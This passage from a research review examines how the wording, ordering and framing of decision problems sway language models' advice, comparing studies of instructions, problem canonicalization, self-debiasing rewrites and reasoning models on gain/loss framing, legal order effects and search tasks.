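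Newer models also still have some biases. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models follow expected value by default, and that one of them, Qwen3, shows little sign of loss aversion. But Qwen3 substantially preferred known odds to unknown ones, much like the large models that Bini and colleagues tested on the urn question. Gao and colleagues found that another version, Qwen3-32B, overreacted to recent movements in a text version of the forecasting task.

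Choosing the option with the higher average does not settle the 1,000/2,000 problem, because its two options have the same average. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took a gamble 99% of the time when the gamble's average was higher than the alternative's, 3% when it was lower, and 28% when the two were equal. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3 were also less predictable in ties, gambling between 26% and 38% of the time. These figures pool gains with losses, so the wording might still decide ties even for a model that handles unequal gambles almost perfectly.

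## Telling a model to ignore wording, compared with rewriting the problem

The rational-investor prompt left models to infer that wording should not affect a choice. Zhang and colleagues told models this directly, and compared that instruction with rewriting the problem to remove the differences in wording. Their instruction is the closest known to a statement of invariance, and no published experiment appears to have stated the principle to a model by name. The term does appear in research on language models, but as a standard for judging them. For instance, *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) reports that a model called JevK5 violates "Description Invariance", because adding neutral descriptions to the answer options changes the probabilities it gives them.

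### The same odds as success or as failure

Zhang and colleagues started from 240 high-stakes decisions, divided equally among healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. They paired each decision with four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and worded each probability in three ways, which made 2,880 prompts. In one decision, a person is considering signing a settlement in a workplace dispute. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that signing will lead to a favourable legal outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. The third wording is meant to be neutral, but it is much like the gain wording because it also gives the chance of a positive outcome.

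Seven models answered the questions: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-VL-235B, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their recommendations differed between the gain and loss wordings in 2,153 of 6,644 cases (32.4%). In 98.1% of these changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain". The other 42 were reversals between yes and no.

When the wording switched from gain to loss, most of the changes were toward no. The model went from uncertain to no in 1,301 cases and from yes to uncertain in another 681. These two patterns make up 92% of the changes, whereas random variation would push answers in both directions about equally. Three people also rated 140 pairs of answers on a five-point scale, without knowing which wording had produced them. They judged that the answers to the loss wording made the action seem riskier (3.51 against 3.24) and steered the user more directly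 (3.55 against 3.23).

GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive model, with changes in 63.3% of cases. The other six ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 33.4% for GPT-5. The wording also mattered more when the odds were poor. On a scale of 1 to 5, the loss wording raised the models' risk rating of each action by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20%, but by 0.11 when it was 80%.

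These results seem to conflict with those of Ge and colleagues, who found reasoning models insensitive to gain and loss framing. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its advice changed in 32.6% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. The difference is probably due to the tasks. Ge and colleagues' gambles include every payoff, so a model can calculate which option is better on average. In Zhang and colleagues' settlement case, a model cannot calculate whether a 60% chance of a favourable outcome justifies signing, because the prompt does not state what the settlement offers or what would happen if the person refused. The wording can therefore have more influence on the answer.

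### One instruction and one rewrite

Zhang and colleagues tested their two corrections on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They rewrote 40 decisions from the benchmark in a more conversational style, used eight to check their prompts and held out the other 32 for the test. Each model answered every prompt three times so the researchers could measure how often its answers to the same prompt differed.

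The instruction came before the user's question and had three parts:

- Before giving advice, identify the chance of a positive outcome and the complementary chance of a negative one.
- Base the recommendation on the underlying probabilities and the facts, "not on whether the outcome is phrased in positive or negative terms".
- Point out anything important that the user has left out.

Canonicalization had no instruction. It replaced the sentence about the odds with one that gave both chances. For the settlement, the model would read roughly the following:

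| Correction | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| None | There is a 60% chance that signing will lead to a favourable outcome. | There is a 40% chance that signing will not lead to a favourable outcome. |
| Instruction | The instruction, then the 60% sentence | The instruction, then the 40% sentence |
| Canonicalization | The chance of a positive outcome is 60%, and the chance of no positive outcome is 40%. | The same sentence as in the gain version |

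The instruction helped, but canonicalization helped much more:

| Correction | Recommendation changed | Direct yes–no reversals | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Instruction | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Canonicalization | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Without any correction, answers to identical prompts disagreed 7.1% of the time, so wording accounts for about 27 of the 34 percentage points in the top row. The instruction removed about 11 of those 27 points, and canonicalization removed all of them. The 11-point figure is approximate because adding an instruction could also change how much a model's answers vary even when the prompt is the same.

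The request to state any missing information makes the result harder to interpret. Nearly all of these decisions lack important information, so the request might lead a model to answer "uncertain" more often whichever wording it sees. Its recommendations would then change less often even if it were just as sensitive to the wording. Knowing how many answers were "uncertain" under each correction would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. However, the effect of wording on the risk ratings also fell by more than half, and extra "uncertain" answers would not obviously cause that. The instruction therefore probably did make the models somewhat less sensitive to wording.

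### Why the rewritten problems got steady answers

Canonicalization turned the two versions of each problem into the same text, so its rate of change was bound to be close to the 7.1% for repeats, however well the model understood probabilities. This made the comparison with the instruction uneven, because a model given the instruction still had to overlook a difference in wording that canonicalization removed.

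Someone also has to choose the standard form. Zhang and colleagues' sentence gives the chance of success before the chance of failure. The reverse order would be just as complete but might make a model more cautious. Comparing the two orders would better test whether a model chooses consistently when it has both figures, because the texts would still differ.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when a model can read both the gain and the loss description while the original wording stays in place. It used four scenarios modelled on the disease problem. In each, 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of land are at risk, and the safe option keeps a third for certain. Before choosing, the model could open up to four of seven information cards. The card on benefits describes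 what each option would save, and the card on the worst case describes what it would lose. The cards were the same in the gain and loss versions, and the models were given no instruction to ignore the wording.

Without cards, all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. With cards, this gap was smaller in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and number of cards, but it was clearly within 10 points, the researchers' threshold for a negligible effect, in only two. The change varied widely by model. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 79 to 32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66.

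Even these reductions may overstate how much the extra descriptions helped. Most of the details on the cards count against the gamble, so they could have pushed models towards the safe option under the loss wording without making them less sensitive to wording. Adding the cards also changed the prompt's format. Still, large gaps remained in Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini, so a second description does not seem to be enough on its own.

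### Finding the equivalence and accepting the principle

A model can break invariance because it doesn't recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, or because the wording influences its choice even when it does. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) separates the two causes formally. It treats options as pieces of text, whereas standard theories define them by their outcomes and so automatically count two descriptions of the same outcomes as one option. In this theory, a decision maker knows that 90 of 100 patients living is the same event as 10 of 100 dying only if that fact is on a separate list of facts they take for granted. Someone whose list lacks it could fully accept invariance and still choose differently when the wording changes.

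Zhang and colleagues cover both requirements by instructing the model to find the complementary probability and not to be swayed by the phrasing. All three models can easily compute 100 − 40 = 60, so they were probably able to find the equivalence, yet their advice still changed in 22.8% of cases.

The models may have been able to find it, but not before they had to answer. The researchers asked for answers in a fixed format that began with the recommendation and ended with a brief explanation. A model that does not reason privately before answering would have chosen yes, no or uncertain before writing down either probability. The procedure that followed the rational-investor sentence had the same problem. Putting the explanation first would be an easy way to test this.

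Another possibility is that the models treated the wording as information about the user. Someone who mentions the chance that a settlement will go badly may have unstated doubts about it, and a human adviser might reasonably treat the remark as a hint. McKenzie and colleagues made this argument about framing effects in people, and it is stronger here than in the gambles with money because the scenarios leave out so much information. The instruction left such hints in the prompt and told the models to disregard them, whereas canonicalization removed them.

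The instruction's position may also matter. *Framing Matters* (2026) tested a generic instruction about values against other kinds of framing, such as value-laden language. The instruction worked best in the system prompt, the text a developer sets before the conversation starts, though even there it hardly affected one of the models, Mistral. When it came directly before or after the question, it did little and often made the model more sensitive to framing. Zhang and colleagues put their instruction directly before the user's question, so a different position might have given a better result.

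Researchers would have to test the two requirements separately to learn which one the models failed to meet. One prompt would state only the equivalence: "A 40% chance of failure is the same as a 60% chance of success." Another would state only the principle: "Do not let the way the odds are phrased affect your advice." If the equivalence alone worked as well as the full instruction, the models' main problem would be converting the odds. If it did nothing, the models would also need the instruction to disregard the wording.

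### Letting the model do the rewriting

Zhang and colleagues could easily put their problems into a standard form because each one had a slot for the sentence about the odds. Real questions have no such slot, so a system would have to find the probability in the user's message, check that there are only two possible outcomes and supply the missing probability. A language model could do this itself, and researchers had already asked models to rewrite prompts to counter a range of other biases.

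*Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, introduced a set of tests called BiasBuster. In one test, the model acts as a university admissions officer. GPT-4 admitted 37.5% of students when asked whether it would admit each one, and 78.0% when asked whether it would reject each one. A general warning to be mindful of cognitive bias widened this gap from 40.5 percentage points to 47.

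They then asked GPT-4 to rewrite the question so that it would not bias a reviewer, and to answer the new version. They called this "self-help". The admission rates became 27.0% and 28.0%, close to each other and to the 30% that the prompt gave as typical for the programme. Rewriting worked less well for GPT-3.5 Turbo, reducing the gap from 16.5 points to 8, whereas the general warning reduced it to 3.5.

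GPT-4's result is more informative than the success of Zhang and colleagues' canonicalization, because GPT-4 rewrote each version separately and nothing guaranteed that the two rewrites would be alike. It must have been able to detect that asking about rejection slanted the question, since it removed that slant when rewriting. It did not use this ability when deciding, even after a warning. GPT-4 therefore seems to have needed a separate step to apply what it knew about this kind of framing.

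Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, divided the rewriting into three steps, which they call self-adaptive cognitive debiasing:

1. Split the prompt into sentences and decide whether each may contain a cognitive bias.
2. If any do, work out which biases they contain and give reasons.
3. Rewrite the prompt to remove those biases while keeping the task.

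The model then repeats the process on the new version until it finds no more bias. Only then does it answer the question.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on questions in finance, medicine and law that had known answers. They planted sentences in the prompts to push the model towards the wrong answer. One type of sentence stated that 70% of the questions had that answer, another that most people chose it, and a third that a mistake would bring severe punishment if the model chose the other option. Some prompts contained all three. The table gives GPT-4o's average accuracy across these conditions, with 100 questions in each:

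| Method | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 32.3% | 50.0% |
| General warning | 72.0% | 43.3% | 64.3% |
| A single rewrite (self-help) | 92.5% | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Three steps, repeated | 95.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |

As with BiasBuster, rewriting worked far better than a warning. Using three steps instead of a single rewrite added only about 3 points for GPT-4o but helped weaker models more. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the finance questions was 62.0% with a single rewrite and 85.3% with the three steps. A single rewrite can miss some of the biasing text. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, it removed two of the three planted sentences but kept the claim about what most people think, and the model still answered wrongly.

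In these tests, the model could solve the problem by deleting a sentence, and it did so in the published examples. With gain and loss framing, the model could not delete the sentence "there is a 40% chance that signing will not lead to a favourable outcome", because only that sentence gives the odds. It would have to restate the sentence, and Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the three steps lead a model to do that.

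Deletion can also remove information that should affect the decision. The threat of punishment is supposed to trigger loss aversion, and Lyu and colleagues count a model as wrong if the threat changes its answer. That is fair when the only aim is to get the facts right, but in other decisions, such as the college's decision whether to support a failing student, the right answer depends on the penalties. A model that deleted them as a source of bias could no longer work out when to act.

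### Putting the question the other way round

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DEFRAME*, use rewriting differently. Their method keeps the original question and adds its opposite, so that the model can take both into account. It works on social stereotypes and requires four calls to the model for each question:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question by finding the one evaluative phrase and replacing it with its opposite.
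3. It reads both questions and writes a paragraph of guidelines for answering them consistently and without bias.
4. It checks its original answer against the guidelines and revises it if necessary.

The third call makes the model write something like its own statement of invariance, though with fairness as the main aim.

The main test describes a situation and asks about the people in it. For example, only a man and a woman are left after a party, and one version of the question asks who was acting calmly and reasonably, while the other asks who was acting irrationally. The model can answer the man, the woman, or not enough information. Lim and colleagues measured how far a model's answers followed stereotypes under each version and took the difference between the two. Their method reduced this difference by 92% and overall bias by 93%, averaged over eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

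But the researchers used only situations that give no evidence either way, so the right answer is always that there is not enough information. A model that learned to give that answer every time would score perfectly without understanding anything about wording. The prompts may have encouraged that habit. Lim and colleagues also tested a shorter version of the method, with prompts as close as possible to the originals, and its request for guidelines recommends answers such as "cannot determine" or "unknown" when evidence is lacking.

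This cannot be the whole explanation, because the method also reduced the difference between the two versions on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an insurer should approve or reject a claim. Simple instructions to be fair had unstable effects on those decisions and sometimes increased the difference.

Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time to find out which of them mattered. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where 0 means that the wording made no difference to the bias score:

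| Steps included | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Guidelines and revision | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite question, guidelines and revision | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The opposite question, which is the part that deals specifically with framing, made a clear difference for disability but almost none for gender or race once the model had guidelines. Much of this model's improvement came from a second look at the answer with a reminder to be fair.

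The method would also go wrong on probabilities. When the model writes the opposite question, it is supposed to replace one phrase and leave everything else alone, including any numbers. If it followed these instructions exactly, "a 60% chance of success" would become "a 60% chance of failure". That is a different problem with worse odds, so giving both versions the same advice would be a mistake.

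### A new kind of problem

Each of these methods depends on knowing something in advance about how the wording might mislead. The 1,000/2,000 problem is a good way to see how much this matters, because its two versions differ in the starting sum and not in the probabilities. Nobody has tried the methods on it, but their prompts suggest what would happen:

| Method | What it needs in advance | Likely effect on the 1,000/2,000 problem |
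|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' instruction | The misleading part is the positive or negative phrasing of an outcome | The model should ignore the phrasing, but has no cue to add the starting sum |
| Zhang and colleagues' canonicalization | The place where the odds appear, and the fact that there are only two outcomes | Both chances are 50%, so stating them leaves the two versions different |
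| Self-help and the three-step method | No particular bias, but the model must recognise the bias for itself | The model might delete the starting sum as a distraction, which would make the versions truly different |
| Lim and colleagues' method | A single evaluative phrase with a clear opposite | The model would turn a gain into a loss of the same size and leave the starting sum unchanged |

Canonicalization could handle this problem if its designer switched to a standard form that gives the final sums. But the designer would have to know that this form was needed, and a problem about insurance premiums might need another. Zhang and colleagues' held-out scenarios do not test this kind of transfer, because the decisions, though new to the prompts, came from the same four fields, used the same four probabilities and presented the odds in the same kind of sentence.

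A plain statement of invariance would apply to all of these problems without any changes, but the model would have to find the right standard form itself.

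## Asking for careful reasoning without naming a principle

Most of the evidence suggests that a general request for careful reasoning doesn't work as well as stating a principle. It should work as well if a stated principle helps only by signalling that the question needs care, and it would be easier to use because the writer doesn't have to know which feature of the problem might mislead the model. But telling a model to be careful has had small and erratic effects, whereas models trained to reason do much better on problems they can settle by calculation.

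### The same evidence in a different order

The order in which evidence appears should not affect a verdict. Suppose the odds that a defendant is guilty start at 1 to 1, incriminating evidence multiplies them by 4, and exonerating evidence halves them. The final odds are 2 to 1, a 67% chance of guilt, in either order, because 1 × 4 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 4 = 2.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case began with the charges, followed by one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, in either order. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half of the conditions, it also gave a rating after the first passage. Each model gave 720 final ratings, and the researchers compared them with those of about 120 people from an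 earlier experiment, including judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

| | Final rating, incriminating passage first | Final rating, incriminating passage last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with an early rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with an early rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
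| People, with an early rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Putting the incriminating evidence last added about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 0.4 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 for people, averaged over the two procedures. Bessis and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from ordinary writing, where later statements often update or conclude earlier ones.

The early rating also affected the final one, although it added no evidence. It raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, but raised GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating passage came last. In people, it shifted the final rating towards whichever passage came last. A model's first rating may influence its second, but the researchers would need to ask an unrelated question in the middle to find out whether the rating itself was responsible.

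### Three ways of asking for care

Bessis and colleagues then tried three changes to the instructions, based on OpenAI's advice about writing prompts. The table shows how each changed the order effect, the difference that the order of the evidence made to the final rating.

| What the model had to do | Change for GPT-4o | Change for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act as a legal expert, with impartiality, fairness and accuracy | −0.19 (could be chance) | +0.03 (could be chance) |
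| Take its time and reason carefully and thoroughly before judging | −0.32 | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Be prepared to justify its judgement from specific parts of the case | −0.16 (could be chance) | +0.39 |

Asking for careful reasoning removed about a fifth of GPT-4o's order effect and left GPT-5.2's unchanged. Asking for a justification roughly doubled GPT-5.2's order effect. The researchers do not explain why. A model that has to cite particular evidence might rely more on the passage it has just read, but nobody has tested this.

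Telling the model to act as a legal expert was an odd remedy, because the human data came partly from judges and lawyers, whom earlier work had found susceptible to the same biases. A model that imitated them faithfully would still be affected by the order.

As Bessis and colleagues describe them, none of the three prompts told the model that the order of the evidence should not matter, so the experiment cannot show whether naming the principle would have worked better than asking for care. Zhang and colleagues' instruction did name the feature to ignore, and it removed about two-fifths of the effect of wording on their models' advice. That is more than the fifth in Bessis and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks and measures are too different for a fair comparison.

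The models also had little opportunity to do what the prompts asked. They had to answer with only a number, so neither could write out its reasoning first. The researchers deliberately avoided this technique, called chain of thought, because the written reasoning might have acted like another early verdict. GPT-5.2 can reason privately before it answers, but the researchers left that setting at its default and do not report whether it did so. Their results show the effect of telling a model to reason carefully, which may be quite different from the effect of careful reasoning.

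A simple follow-up would add the sentence "The order of the evidence is arbitrary and should not affect your rating" to the prompt, and test it both with and without letting the model write out its reasoning. It should also use more cases, because thousands of answers to the same six cases give precise averages for those cases but are weak evidence about others.

Canonicalization would be easy here, since a court could always put the evidence in the same order. But someone would have to choose the order, and with GPT-4o that choice would shift the average rating by about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale.

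### When the context may be a good reason

Other researchers have given models room to reason and still found that they are sensitive to context. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They built about 140,000 questions from 100 products, varying the prices, the quality and the shopper's introduction. The introductions came in pairs, one suggesting a purchase for pleasure and the other a practical purchase. For a chef's knife, they went roughly like this:

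| What the introduction describes | Pleasure | Practical |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | The old knife is worn, and the shopper wants a solid replacement without overpaying |
| Shop | A specialist page with staff picks and notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | A gift card from a birthday | An ordinary checking account |
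| Justification | A small treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase with no reason for a treat |
| Focus | How the knife would improve the experience of using it | How to complete the purchase, and the trade-offs |

On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product after the pleasure introduction as after the practical one. The justification pair had the largest effect, raising the rate of expensive choices by 248%. The payment pair had the smallest, at 36%. Most of the gap came from the practical introductions lowering the rate of expensive choices. When the shopper said only "I need a chef's knife", the models chose the expensive product almost as often as they did for someone shopping for pleasure.

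More capable models were not reliably less sensitive. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both reasoned before answering, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. Sun and colleagues also ran all four Qwen 3 models in thinking mode, which lets them write out their reasoning before answering. This increased the effect in two of the models and did not reduce it in any.

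The two introductions usually aren't equivalent descriptions of one problem, which makes these results less damaging. Sun and colleagues designed them to change how the shopper sees the purchase without changing how useful the product is. But a person who wants to avoid overpaying has stated a preference about price, and a good shop assistant would act on it. Someone who wants a treat may value quality more than usual. Invariance doesn't require the same choice for two shoppers who want different things. The researchers suggest that the models may be inferring what each user wants, which could explain why the most advanced models they tested reacted most strongly.

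On this reading, reasoning could justifiably increase the effect, because a model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice the shopper's hint. The models otherwise responded sensibly enough to price and quality. Doubling the relative price of the better product made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely to choose it.

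The payment pair comes closest to a test of invariance. The shopper keeps any unspent money either way, so a dollar from the gift card should be worth about as much as a dollar from the bank account. Different recommendations could still be reasonable, though, because many gift cards work only in certain shops, which makes the money on them slightly less valuable. In a cleaner test, the shopper would say that the payment method doesn't affect how much they want to spend. If the models still recommended the expensive knife more often to people with gift cards, that would be hard to defend.

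### Models trained to reason

The evidence that reasoning helps comes mainly from gambles with stated odds and payoffs, where the model has little to infer about the chooser. Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models usually take the option with the higher average payoff. These models also gave nearly the same answers when the two options swapped places, while the order strongly affected conversational models' answers.

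The gap was similar on Ge and colleagues' measure of gain and loss framing, which doesn't quite test invariance. Surprisingly, the 360 people who took the same test were closer to the reasoning models than to the conversational ones on both order and framing.

Some of the conversational models' trouble with losses looks more like random choice than a preference for risk. When Ge and colleagues fitted a simple model of choice to each set of answers, GPT-4.1 was fairly decisive about gains but almost random about losses. The same was true of the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, but not of the version trained for mathematics. The researchers warn against treating the fitted numbers as precise, but the contrast suggests that training in mathematics can help a model handle losses as well as gains.

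Ge and colleagues tested whether a prompt could produce the same improvement by asking each model for its choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical one. The one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to choosing the higher average payoff. The mathematical explanation often helped less, perhaps because conversational models respond by writing more without calculating better. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with either kind of explanation. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed, presumably because they were already doing the calculation.

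The experiment did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so some explanations may have come too late to help, as in the rational-investor experiment.

Even models trained to reason can do worse when a problem leaves more of the work to them. In another version of the gambles, Ge and colleagues replaced the odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model could estimate the average. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 did nearly as well as before. Most of the open models, including those trained to reason, moved much further from choosing the higher average, especially the smaller ones. This shows that a model can handle a problem well in one form and badly in another that contains nearly the same information. It is not a strict failure of invariance, because a list of random payoffs is not exactly equivalent to the odds that produced it.

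### Coherent preferences are not enough

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether models obey the four axioms behind expected utility. Two of them, transitivity and independence, were described earlier. Completeness requires a chooser to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Continuity requires that, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If a chooser obeys all four, its preferences fit some set of utilities. Models that wrote out their thinking obeyed the axioms more often than models that answered directly, across several families and sizes.

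None of the four axioms is invariance. A model could rank every option coherently when the outcomes appear as gains, and rank them differently but just as coherently when the same outcomes appear as losses. It would satisfy all four axioms within each wording but give contradictory advice across the two. The improvement on the axioms is good evidence that reasoning makes preferences more orderly, but only indirect evidence about framing.

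Thinking also left some of Qwen3's strange prices uncorrected. Its selling price for an object was lower than its buying price for the same object, whereas people usually ask for more when selling. Anyone who traded at Qwen3's prices would lose money each time they bought something and sold it again. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to offer fair prices instead of prices that benefit themselves.

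Another experiment shows how reasoning can let an irrelevant cue affect the choice. When the prompt told Qwen3 to imagine being afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was better on average. In one published example, the prompt offered a larger version of the model $100 today or $105 tomorrow. Without the instruction to imagine fear, the model wrote several paragraphs about interest rates and concluded that the two options were equally good, even though 5% a day is far more than any bank pays. With the instruction, it reasoned that a frightened person would want security and took the $100.

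This is partly because the model was following an instruction to play a frightened person, and the retail-investor role probably worked in a similar way. But it also means we can't rely on reasoning to filter out whatever a prompt contains. A model may use its reasoning to work out what the prompt seems to require, whether that is a calculation, a character or a shopper's mood.

### When calculation leaves a tie

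A reasoning model also needs something to calculate. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models scenarios with a safe option, a moderately risky one and a very risky one. All three had the same average result, so calculating the average could not settle the choice. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 in order of risk and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. A positive difference means the loss wording made the model take more risk.

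| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Change of career | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |

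Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and the average framing shift, ignoring direction, was 0.57 points in both modes. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did slightly better, at 0.42. Models that calculated expected values were not reliably less affected by framing. But when Payne removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 only the numbers, the framing effects disappeared.

However, the choices behind the largest effect in the table are reasonable. The score is level in the gain version of the championship game, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. The tactics have matching numbers, but a coach who is 15 points down gains nothing from a safe half-point and has good reason to gamble. Removing the story removed this difference in score along with the emotive language, so the effect's disappearance does not prove that the language was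 the cause.

The ties still help to reconcile Payne's results with those of Ge and colleagues. When the options have equal averages, a model can't choose between them by calculation, so it has to decide on some other basis. Much the same is true of Zhang and colleagues' advice questions, which leave out the payoffs, and of many decisions that people bring to a chatbot.

### The same choice with different probabilities

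An experiment that records only choices can miss the influence of wording altogether, as TypeSafe AI's model Jev illustrates. Jev supplies quick decisions to other software and writes no reasoning. For each question, it returns a probability for every option and selects the most probable. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it a classic choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average outcome, and an edited version that was less likely to have appeared in its training data.

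Framing barely affected Jev's choices. In the classic problem, it chose the certain outcome every time under gain wording and 97% of the time under loss wording. People in the original experiment chose it 72% of the time under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. In the edited problem, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 answers.

The probabilities behind those choices moved a great deal. In the classic problem, the loss wording raised the probability of the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. We can see how large that is from Jev's confidence score, which for two options is

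confidence = 2 × (probability of the chosen option) − 1.

Under gain wording, confidence was about 90%, so Jev assigned the certain option a probability of about 95%. Under loss wording, confidence fell to between 16% and 25%, which puts that probability at about 60%. The certain option still had the higher probability, so the choice rarely changed. In the edited problem, loss wording lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by 11 points, so loss wording does not always make Jev favor the gamble more.

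Such shifts matter when software acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically if the model assigns its answer a probability of at least 80%, and otherwise passes the request to a person. A change from 83% to 77% would send the customer to a person even though the model's answer stayed the same. A shift could also change the choice itself when the decision is closer. If the gamble in the classic problem had been a little more attractive, Jev might have chosen it under loss wording and refused it under gain wording.

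The same caution applies to reasoning models, which Ge and colleagues found to be more decisive than conversational ones. A model that picks the better gamble ten times out of ten may be unaffected by the wording, or the wording may affect it too weakly to change its choice. Researchers could distinguish these cases by testing options closer in value, or by recording probabilities where the model provides them.

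Jev's steady choices in two framing problems are a poor guide to how it would do in a third, because its success on another well-known problem did not extend to similar ones. In that problem, people judge whether someone is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Jev was right in all 500 answers to the original problem but wrong in all 500 to an edited one. Across 30 more problems of this kind, it was wrong 54% of the time.

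### Newer models that look for their own evidence

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the most recent models in these experiments. They told all ten, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to think step by step. Each model had to search a small collection of documents to answer a question about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium. Some documents supported the right name and others a wrong one.

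The first page of search results always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document. Moving the document for the wrong name to the top made Opus 5 give that name 26 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models, where it ranged from about 8 to 66 points. Claude Fable 5 left too many questions unanswered for a firm conclusion.

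Yet when Xiao and Yu supplied all of the relevant documents in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The models were told to think step by step in both conditions, so the instruction was not enough to prevent order effects while they were searching. Opus 5's mistakes came from not opening the document for the right name. When the wrong name came first, it gave that name in 43% of the 142 trials where it left the document unopened and in none of the 58 where it opened it. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, gave the wrong name in 69% of trials even after opening the document for the right one.

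The results with full documents are better than those of Bessis and colleagues, whose models also had all the evidence. Xiao and Yu's models were mostly newer and could write out their reasoning. Xiao and Yu's task was also easier in one respect. In the example they print, three documents support the right name and two support the wrong one, so a model can count them, whereas a criminal case requires it to weigh different kinds of evidence. Xiao and Yu did not test the models without the instruction to think step by step, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from it.

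They did test two more specific instructions, in trials where the user had suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. One instruction told models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, and the other told them to open at least one source for each candidate answer. The user's wrong suggestion reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points but had no clear effect on Opus 5's. Both instructions specify what being careful would involve, which the legal prompts left vague, but neither names a principle of choice.

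Both OpenAI models in the experiment became more accurate as they found or read more of the opposing evidence. Searching for opposing evidence also raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points, while the instruction to read both sides barely changed it. GLM-5 improved by 30 points when told to look for opposing evidence, even though it opened hardly any more of it. When MiniMax M2.5 was given the same instruction, it opened opposing evidence in 7 percentage points more of its trials but became 10.5 points less accurate.

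## How describing a bias can bring it out

A warning has to describe the mistake it warns against, and the description can give a model a pattern to copy. That may be why the warning from Bini and colleagues, mostly a summary of prospect theory, lowered the share of rational answers. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih tested copying more directly in ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Their results suggest that stating a rule is safer than describing how people break it, although copying doesn't explain every bias in language models.

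### Two currencies with the same value

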